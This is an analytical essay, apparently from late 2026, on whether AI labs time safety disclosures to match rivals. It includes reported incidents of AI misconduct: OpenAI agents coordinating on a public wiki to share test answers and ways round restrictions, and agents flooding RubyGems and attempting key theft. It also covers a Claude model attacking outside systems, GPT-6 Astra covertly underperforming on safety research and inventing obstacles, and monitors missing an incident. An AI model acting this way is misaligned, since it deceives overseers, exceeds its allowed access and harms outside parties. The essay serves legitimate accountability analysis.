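All but one of these gaps are shorter than the nine days between OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports in July 2026. But in every case, the lab that published second had been working on the issue, or had said much the same thing, before its rival published.

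### Biological weapons in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop outsiders from stealing it. Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold for biology in its Preparedness Framework. Axios noted in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that Anthropic had issued its own warning the month before.

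Both companies had already given the same warning in February, so the second of these two announcements may not have been a reply to the first. In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Wu (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, dated the card to 24 February. The next day, in the system card for its deep research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon.

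Neither company could have produced its February warning in response to the other's. Anthropic had tested six versions of its model during development and run trials with human participants. OpenAI had run biology tests on laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten practical knowledge. Someone at OpenAI could have strengthened the wording overnight, but the results behind it must have taken much longer. Anthropic also wrote in its card that most frontier models might soon face similar difficulties, in effect predicting a common cause three months before the summer's announcements.

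Those announcements mostly followed product launches. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent on 17 July and to GPT-5 on 7 August. Google did something similar with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed these models and xAI's Grok 4 in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, and observed that until May 2025 the companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Launch timing explains xAI's announcement least well. xAI released Grok 4 in July but acknowledged the danger only in August, after the other three labs had spoken about their own models. It may have been responding to its rivals, or its paperwork may have been slow.

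The statements were alike because the labs used similar thresholds. A model reaches High in OpenAI's framework if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training, and Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold is similar. Both companies had set these thresholds before they had a model close to reaching them.

The thresholds did not fix the dates, however, because neither company had established that its model had reached one. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and gave the same explanation for GPT-5. Both companies acted as a precaution, which left them some choice about when to act. Anthropic's precaution in May could have made it awkward for OpenAI to launch a comparable model in July without one.

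Stein-Perlman raised another difficulty for the common-cause explanation. The companies had denied that their previous generation of models was dangerous, but Stein-Perlman thought they had not shown that it was safe. If that is right, some labs could have issued their warnings months earlier, and the change that summer was partly in their willingness to do so. Even so, a lab hoping to win attention from a rival's warning would presumably have promoted its own warning more. Google published almost nothing about its safeguards, and Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims about its safeguards dubious.

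Labs imitated each other mostly in the rules they adopted. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that defines ASL-3, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later built filters like its own for bioweapon requests. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, though the order in which the policies appeared supports the claim. Once several labs had similar rules, they were likely to make similar announcements whenever their models reached similar levels of skill, whether or not any lab timed its announcements to match a rival's.

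### Google's and Anthropic's misuse reports

On 5 November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had begun using malware that consults AI models while it runs. Eight days later, Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic said it detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated it over the next ten days. It had therefore known about the campaign for about seven weeks when Google's report came out, which is the order of events that sheltering predicts. Google's report could at most have affected the day on which Anthropic published.

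The content of Anthropic's report makes sheltering unlikely, though. A lab that hides behind a rival's bad news wants its own to seem ordinary by comparison. Anthropic described an operation against roughly thirty organisations in which AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and presented it as the first of its kind, whereas some of the malware Google described was still experimental. Anthropic's presentation fits publicity matching better, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic thought the case was remarkable and published the report when it was ready.

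The two companies were also publishing misuse reports regularly. Google had described misuse of Gemini in January 2025, Anthropic had published a collection of cases in August, and OpenAI had published one in October. When three companies each publish several such reports a year, two will sometimes appear in the same fortnight. Evidence of when Anthropic chose 13 November would show whether Google's report influenced that choice, but Anthropic has not published any.

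### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's restricted models

Critics cite the Mythos episode more often than any other as a case of imitation. In their account, Anthropic held back a model because it was dangerous, Altman mocked the decision as marketing, and OpenAI then held back a model of its own, though the dates don't fit this account neatly. Walker and TechCrunch both told it this way, TechCrunch in a report that AIChief republished as *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*.

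OpenAI had begun restricting access two months before Mythos. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Much as it had with biology, the company said that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking precautions. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI invited security researchers to apply for models that were more capable or less restricted than the public ones.

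Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also warned that other developers would soon have similar capabilities.

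Two days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was "finalizing" a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Axios first described this as a staggered release of OpenAI's next general model, then corrected the story. On 14 April OpenAI offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) presented the release as a contest with Anthropic.

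Altman made the remark about "fear-based marketing" only after that, on 21 April, on a podcast that Index.vn quoted. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then sells shelters to chosen customers. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reported that he accepted in the same interview that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release. On 30 April he said that OpenAI would soon give another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders", and the limited preview began on 7 May. So OpenAI restricted a model after Altman's remark, but it had also restricted one the week before the remark, under a programme it had been running since February.

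OpenAI may still have hurried the April announcement because of Mythos. A week is very little time to train, test and launch a specialised model from nothing, but OpenAI could easily have brought forward the launch of one that was nearly finished. OpenAI also seems to have had Anthropic in mind when it wrote *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A week after Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations to receive Mythos, OpenAI used that text to object to companies that "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

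If OpenAI was replying to Anthropic, its reply was reassuring. OpenAI wrote that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough to release its current models widely, and that it expected those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful models coming soon. A lab trying to match Anthropic's alarm would have said that its model, too, was too dangerous for the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and restricted only the more permissive version to vetted users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI did not design the restricted version to be significantly more capable than the public one. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for security customers, and perhaps over who should control access, but hardly over whose model was more dangerous.

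Independent testing also suggests that the two companies' models had reached similar levels of skill. The UK's AISI ran both on a simulated 32-step attack against a company. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, and that no model before Mythos had finished it. A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank them. Both companies had a reason to limit access that spring, whatever the other did. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that some analysts dismissed the limited releases as marketing, but that most agreed AI hacking skills had reached a dangerous point.

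By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach, replacing Project Glasswing's hand-picked membership with a programme in which security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. Each company seems to have influenced how the other released its models, which is different from prompting the other to warn of danger.

### The June 2026 warnings about self-improving AI

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and called for an internationally coordinated way to slow or pause frontier development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described Anthropic as the first frontier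 lab to call explicitly for such a mechanism.

On Monday 8 June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development. On Wednesday 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for binding regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* compared these texts with the companies' other actions that fortnight. OpenAI filed its preliminary listing papers on the same day as its proposal, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, the day before Amodei's essay.

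One lab could most easily have answered the other in this cluster, because a system card depends on weeks of testing, while two executives can write or revise a policy essay over a weekend. The thresholds also explain less here than they do for biology. In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model below High for AI self-improvement, and neither company presented its June essay as the result of a model crossing a threshold.

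OpenAI may have chosen the day with Anthropic's essay in mind, but most of what it said in June was old, including its call for an international authority. The Star reported that OpenAI went further than Anthropic by predicting that self-improvement would arrive by March 2028, whereas Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain. Altman had announced that date in October 2025 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI also treated self-improvement largely as a goal that could speed up science, while Anthropic emphasized the danger of losing control.

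The Next Web offered a generous reading of the episode, that the companies want rules that would bind their competitors too, and an ungenerous one, that they are seeking "reputational insurance" through essays that require nothing of them. Either motive is possible without one company having copied the other. Apart from Anthropic's figure on code, these warnings were more forecasts and proposals than safety disclosures, so they are weak evidence of how labs handle bad news about their own models.

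### Warnings that rivals did not match

Two months later, on 7 August, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, because hackers might use it to overwhelm defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. On 14 August Anthropic, by contrast, published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. On 18 August OpenAI went further and paused some of its work on models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman as saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

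Anthropic defended its safeguards that week, just after its rival had said that a model might be too dangerous to release. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. If labs match each other's warnings, Anthropic had a good opportunity to do so, because it had its own break-ins to point to and had asked in June for a way to pause the whole industry.

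OpenAI had reasons to delay Astra that had little to do with Anthropic. It could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which it had defined years earlier. It was also under political pressure. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company that it might have broken the law when its models hacked other companies, and Senator Blunt Rochester had written to it the day before the delay. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had already left, and Andrew Freedman, the head of the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left if it had not paused.

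Anthropic's August report can still count as a competitive move. A company may respond to a rival's admission of danger by presenting itself as the safer choice, much as Anthropic had done at the end of its July report. But that kind of competition leads to reassuring reports, while publicity matching would lead to alarming ones. A comparison of dates alone would miss this difference, because Anthropic's report came seven days after the Astra delay and would count as another close pair.

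OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, is harder still to explain as a response to a rival. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

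The report was unflattering to OpenAI as well as to the model. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, the gap had grown during OpenAI's own training, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. They found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and conceded that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Most customers don't want a product that quietly does poor work, and the finding doesn't demonstrate a frightening skill as a hacking result does.

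No rival appears to have published a similar finding in the weeks before OpenAI's report. Anthropic had reported related behaviour almost a year earlier, in November 2025, when an experimental model that had learned to cheat in training also tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. The closest report in time was METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but METR published it the day after OpenAI's report, and it dealt with a different subject. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to publish that week, but it doesn't seem to have been responding to a competitor's warning.

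### Why remembered pairs are weak evidence

People remember the four clusters because the reports came close together, and then cite them as evidence that this is usual. Few people mention a warning that no rival followed when they discuss timing, because it makes a duller story. The clusters are therefore not a representative sample of the labs' warnings.

How people notice announcements adds to the problem. On 14 April 2026 the blogger Willison (2026) described GPT-5.4-Cyber as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", and mentioned in the same post that he had missed the programme OpenAI launched in February. Anyone who first heard of OpenAI's restricted models a week after Mythos would naturally take them for a reply. Choosing different events can also make the pattern disappear. In its account of the growing support for a slowdown, Axios picked out three disclosures that had alarmed the public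 in 2026, on 7 April, 4 June and 21 July. The gaps between them were 58 and 47 days.

It helps to work out how many close pairs chance alone would produce. Suppose that a lab issues N alarming reports a year, on days that have nothing to do with its rivals. In an average stretch of nine days, the gap between the July reports, it will issue 9N/365 of them. If the reports fall independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance that none falls in a given nine-day stretch is exp(−9N/365). The chance that at least one does is therefore

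1 − exp(−9N/365).

If a lab issues six alarming reports a year, the chance that one follows a given rival report within nine days is about 14%. The chance rises to 26% for twelve reports a year and 45% for twenty-four. Twelve is a reasonable figure for OpenAI, which made at least ten alarming announcements between early February and early November 2026, counting its policy proposal in June and its list of incidents in September.

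Those percentages apply to one report and one rival. If four labs each issued twelve alarming reports a year, the chance that at least one of the other three labs would follow any given report within nine days is 1 − exp(−3 × 12 × 9/365), or about 59%. Roughly 28 of the year's 48 reports would be followed that closely by a rival's, even if the labs timed their reports independently. A critic could choose the four or five most striking pairs from among these. The nine-day window also favors the critic's case, because it comes from a pair that had already attracted attention.

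The assumption of randomness is wrong, though, in large part because labs often release models, and the system cards that go with them, at about the same time as their competitors. Suppose that two labs don't react to each other's warnings at all, and that each issues twelve reports a year, eight of them in the same three months. During those months, the chance that one lab's report follows the other's within nine days is about 55%. In the rest of the year it is about 12%. Since two-thirds of the reports come out in the busy months, the average chance is about 41%, compared with 26% if the reports were spread evenly.

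Follow-up reports also distort the calculation. Six of OpenAI's ten announcements came between 20 July and 26 August, and several of those concerned the same break-in. Counting each one as a separate decision to warn the public would exaggerate how often OpenAI makes that decision, and would make its rivals' reports more likely to look like replies.

Labs may also time their model launches to compete with each other, even if they never time their warnings. A lab that brings forward a launch because of a rival's new model brings forward the system card as well, along with any warnings in it. The warnings would then come close together because the labs were competing over products.

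### The list that a proper test would need

Settling the question would require a list of every safety disclosure by every major lab over several years, including routine ones in the appendices of system cards. For each disclosure, the list would need the dates of discovery and publication, whether the report came with a model launch, and any threshold, legal deadline, shared contractor or press inquiry that could have determined the publication date. It would also need to include incidents that a lab knew about but kept quiet, such as Google's break-ins in August 2026, because a theory of when labs disclose incidents should also predict when they withhold them.

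Someone would then have to judge how alarming each report was, preferably without knowing what rivals had published that week. Otherwise, Anthropic's reassuring report of August 2026 might be counted as a match for the Astra delay.

The researcher could use such a list to compare how often a lab publishes in the nine days before a rival's report and in the nine days after. If launch seasons or similar capabilities explain the clusters, the two figures should be about the same, since neither lab is waiting for the other. If labs respond to each other, more reports should come after than before. But a lab that always reaches a given skill a week later than its rival, or takes a week longer to write up its tests, would also seem to be following. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison separately for reports that came with a model launch and reports that did not.

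Even if labs published more reports than expected soon after a rival's, that would not show their motive, because a rival's report can also prompt a lab to run its own search, as Anthropic did in July. A researcher would still need to know when each lab made its discovery.

Nobody appears to have published a list of this kind. Stein-Perlman's list comes closest for the biology warnings, but it covers four labs over one summer and dates the warnings only by month.

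## Incidents that outsiders found first

The best evidence of what the labs don't disclose comes from incidents that outsiders found. Two of these, both involving OpenAI, became public a week apart in September 2026. That spring, OpenAI's agents had turned an almost abandoned German website into a message board and flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the programming language Ruby. OpenAI had not told the public about either incident. In the week between, Anthropic disclosed a break-in from January that its own July search had missed.

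### The message board on a German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective searched for other AI agents loose on the internet. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the group's researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to write to. The model's answers included early wikis, which any visitor can edit. In late August the search led the researchers to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

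Agents had begun posting there on 24 May and left roughly 17,000 posts, most of them in one week in June. They were working on timed tests and used the wiki to trade answers and tips for getting round restrictions. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting pages. By 19 June the agents had worked out that the deletions were alphabetical and were making backup copies with names that came last. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

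The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on what the agents had left behind. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Anyone can choose such a name, so this is weak evidence. The researchers also found that visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses had come to the wiki, and that the agents stopped abruptly afterwards. They inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut it down. This is better evidence than the names, because only whoever was running the agents could have stopped them all at once. However, it would look much the same if a test had ended as planned.

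The researchers published on 4 September, the day OpenAI announced its most powerful model, as TechSpot noted, so their timing can be questioned just as the labs' can. An OpenAI spokesperson would not say that day whether the agents belonged to the company or when it had learned of them, and pointed out that the researchers had not shown OpenAI their findings in advance, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the next day and said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and not as a security incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

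The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted the distinction between the two incidents, since the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company and the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the wiki's moderator spent part of June cleaning up after the agents, and there is no public sign that OpenAI told anyone at the site whose agents they were. If the researchers are right about the shutdown, OpenAI said nothing in public for 74 days afterward.

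Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent searching for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Volunteers who joined the search said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this remained unconfirmed, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to any company. Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective said the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the group's first report (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

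### The flood of packages at RubyGems

On 11 May agents began creating accounts on RubyGems, one every two or three minutes, and uploading packages unrelated to software development. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* puts the total at more than 2,000. A member of the RubyGems security team called it a "major malicious attack", and the registry closed sign-ups for four days. The agents published another 88 packages after sign-ups reopened, the last on 18 June. People responding to the attack assumed that humans were behind it.

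Most of the packages collected information that UK local governments had already made public. But on 12 May, the agents also tried to steal users' access keys through an unreported flaw. RubyGems later said it had found no evidence that they succeeded. It fixed the flaw more than two months after the attempt, and might have done so sooner with an early warning from OpenAI.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Nightingale researchers linked the packages to OpenAI in several ways. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki, using the same methods. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had confirmed a week earlier that those agents were its own.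 Without that confirmation, the case would have rested largely on the "oai" labels, which anyone could have added. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reported that RubyGems itself could not tell whether AI agents had made the packages.

After the researchers notified it, OpenAI confirmed on 11 September, exactly four months after the flood began, that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The company also said it was in touch with RubyGems to review the incident. The researchers had understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

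### Unable to find it, or unwilling to say

Willison saw two possibilities if OpenAI really had not told RubyGems. Either the company still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and decided not to contact the victims. "Both of these are bad!" he wrote. Later evidence points to different answers for the two incidents.

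OpenAI knew about the wiki. Two people told Reuters, in a passage that Willison quoted, that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial did not cover the decision not to publish. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident, which implies that it knew about the activity at the time.

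After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI told a regulator about the wiki while keeping it from the public.

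The agents' posts were on public websites for more than two months before anyone connected them with OpenAI, and making the connection took a deliberate search. Willison himself found a cover-up hard to believe because the posts were public, but a company could have kept quiet in the expectation that nobody would look.

The RubyGems case is harder to decide. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that one internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled the alarm of 5 July did not know about it. That board was on one of OpenAI's own services, not on the wiki. Still, it shows that a team at OpenAI can know something that the people who decide what to publish do not. Similarly, someone may have seen odd RubyGems traffic in May without anyone linking it to an attack that was by then public.

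However, the clues were obvious. The attack was public knowledge from 12 May, and the agents had put what looks like an abbreviation of the company's name on hundreds of packages. OpenAI confirmed its role once the researchers told it where to look, so its records were good enough to trace the attack to its agents. This suggests that OpenAI could have discovered its role earlier, but not that it did. The company promised details at the end of its internal investigation. Unless they include the date an employee first connected the agents with the RubyGems attack, and a way to verify it, either of Willison's possibilities could be true.

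### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic's experience makes the first possibility easier to believe, because Anthropic looked hard and still missed a break-in. To publish its July review quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other tests with an open internet connection. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. They included a break-in from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it found it could not abort its task.

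Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring only about break-ins over the internet, since the first pass would have discarded other kinds of misbehaviour. The second pass also relied on an AI model to judge other AI models. Anthropic tested a different set of monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because Claude's written reasoning led them to treat it as a simulation. The reviewer in the big search did catch that incident.

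An outsider played a part here too, although METR had not yet begun its investigation. Anthropic had said in July that the review would include access to all the transcripts, so its staff had to gather them, and the prospect of an outside reader prompted somebody to search them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, commented on the July cases that "logs no one queries are archaeology". The outside review at OpenAI covered only 7 to 13 July, by which time the agents had left the wiki, so the reviewers could not have found it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the reviewers' access was "entirely at OpenAI’s discretion" and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company.

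Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, five days after the wiki report, and that timing could suggest sheltering. Nine days before that disclosure, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still listed only three Anthropic incidents, even though the company had found the overlooked transcripts in August. Anthropic has not said on which day it recognised the break-in. But METR was about to receive the files, so Anthropic could not have expected to keep the incident private for long, and searching 481 million transcripts presumably took some time.

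The rest of what Anthropic published that day does not fit well with the idea that it was hiding behind a rival's bad week. It withdrew its July claim that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's alignment, saying the claim was too strong. It now concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing that the real internet was simulated, and had been reckless in pursuing its tasks. A company trying to avoid attention would have had little reason to retract the most flattering part of its earlier report.

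### What the silence does to the explanations

The three incidents differ most in what is known about the discovery date.

| Incident | Began | When the lab learned | When the affected group heard from the lab | Became public | Delay from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May | By 22 June, on the researchers' reading; weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | No public sign that it did | 4 September | About 3½ months |
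| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 11 May | Unknown | Not before the researchers' inquiries, as they understood it | 11 September | 4 months |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September | About 8 months |

The wiki incident is strong evidence against a simple publicity motive, because OpenAI withheld one of the year's most alarming stories about its models. When it had to discuss RubyGems, it stressed how harmless the tasks were, even though the agents had tried to exploit an unknown flaw, the kind of skill it had emphasised in its July post on Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have advertised its models' power when it was already admitting to an attack, which is different from admitting to attacks in order to advertise.

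Sheltering explains these incidents a little better. OpenAI withheld the bad news about the wiki, as sheltering predicts, but did not release it when other disclosures offered cover. In the first week of August, AISI and Meta both reported break-ins, days after Anthropic had done so, and a dormant wiki full of test answers would have looked mild by comparison. A rival's disclosure may offer less protection to a company that is already the main story, or OpenAI may have been waiting for a better moment, or it may never have meant to publish at all. Its silence is compatible with each of these explanations, and in the case of RubyGems it is also compatible with poor monitoring.

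The way the news came out best fits forced disclosure. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after the researchers had published, and the RubyGems incident after they had notified the company. In each case, it confirmed roughly what the researchers already knew.

Outsiders' discoveries make news only when the lab has not already published the incident, so these cases can't show how much a lab withholds. To estimate that, searchers would have to count every incident they found, including those the lab had already disclosed, and nobody has done this. If they found 20 incidents and the lab had published five of them, the lab would probably be disclosing about a quarter of the incidents that leave public traces. The searchers also found OpenAI's agents partly because the agents kept using the company's name. A rival's agents could have done the same things under another name without anyone tracing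 them.

### Do labs publish only the failures that flatter them?

Critics can adapt the publicity theory to fit these silences by arguing that labs publish failures that make their models look powerful and bury the rest. The wiki fits this version, since agents that trade answers on a test cast doubt on the scores labs advertise. RubyGems fits it less well, because OpenAI published nothing about that attack, even though it used an unknown flaw and was impressive in the same way as the Hugging Face attack. The Hugging Face report is also poor evidence of what OpenAI likes to publish, because OpenAI had little choice about publishing it.

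On 16 September OpenAI released six more cases, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its new policy on such reports. Several were merely embarrassing, such as a model that made up earnings figures when it could not find them. Outsiders could not easily have discovered these, and they don't make the models look formidable. But the six cases came out 12 days after the wiki report, when OpenAI needed to look open, and the company said they did not represent the full range or severity of its incidents.

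OpenAI also gave a more ordinary reason for its delays. It admitted that it had saved incidents for a system card or, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six cases to October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. A lab that batches its findings will often publish them long after discovery, as would a lab that waits for a rival's bad news. To distinguish the two, an observer would need to know whether the batches tend to come out just after such news.

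The claim that labs are more likely to publish failures that flatter them is more plausible than the claim that they publish only those, but it is harder to test. One unflattering report, published without pressure, would refute the stronger claim. To test the weaker one, an outside auditor could draw a random sample from a lab's internal list of incidents and have people rate how each reflects on the lab, without telling them which ones it had published. If the published and unpublished incidents got similar ratings, the critics would be wrong. The auditor would need to choose the sample, because a lab that picked its own could leave out the incidents it wanted to hide.

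At least two reports may have been unforced. One is OpenAI's report of 20 July on the model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. No outsider is known to have been about to expose the incident. But OpenAI also wrote that the model had spent an hour finding a weakness, where earlier models had given up, so a critic could count this among the failures that make a lab's model look capable.

OpenAI's report of 4 November on Astra's poor safety work is much harder to explain as a response to outside pressure. Only OpenAI could have run the comparison behind it, and it could have withheld the unflattering result. It had already promised to report misalignment regularly, which put it under some general pressure to publish something, but nobody outside the company was asking about Astra's safety work.

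## What labs gain and lose by reporting danger

A lab has reason to match a rival's publicity only if reporting danger benefits it, and benefits it more soon after the rival's report. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic raised or sought enormous sums while publishing alarming material, and both also got into trouble with the authorities. The order of events proves little in either case. Investors may buy shares after a warning for unrelated reasons, and even a warning that attracts them may have been published for another purpose. Likewise, a lawsuit over a break-in counts as a loss from reporting it only if the lab would have fared better by staying silent.

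### The stock market listings

The suspicion that the labs were courting investors rests mostly on dates. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Three days later, it warned about self-improving AI. OpenAI filed its own draft on 8 June, the same day it proposed an international body to slow AI down.

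But private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion before either text appeared, according to The Next Web. The June warnings can't explain those prices. At most, they could have kept investors interested until the shares went on sale. Anthropic's went on sale more than five months after the warnings, and OpenAI had still not listed by early December.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributed the company's growth to demand for its models, particularly Claude Code, a tool for programmers. The analyst Lukas Muehlbauer suggested in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to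 own part of a leading AI company. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Nvidia also invested through a private sale alongside the listing, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed with President Trump in September that there was too much alarm about AI.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's worth also changed for financial reasons. The Paypers reported that the estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed investors on its finances, and fell again after technology shares dropped on 5 November. OpenAI reportedly focused on revenue in its pitch to investors that autumn, saying it had grown faster since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has produced evidence that buyers found Astra more attractive because OpenAI had called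 it dangerous, though they may have.

The prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October contains a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This can look like doom marketing, but companies preparing to list commonly disclose long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

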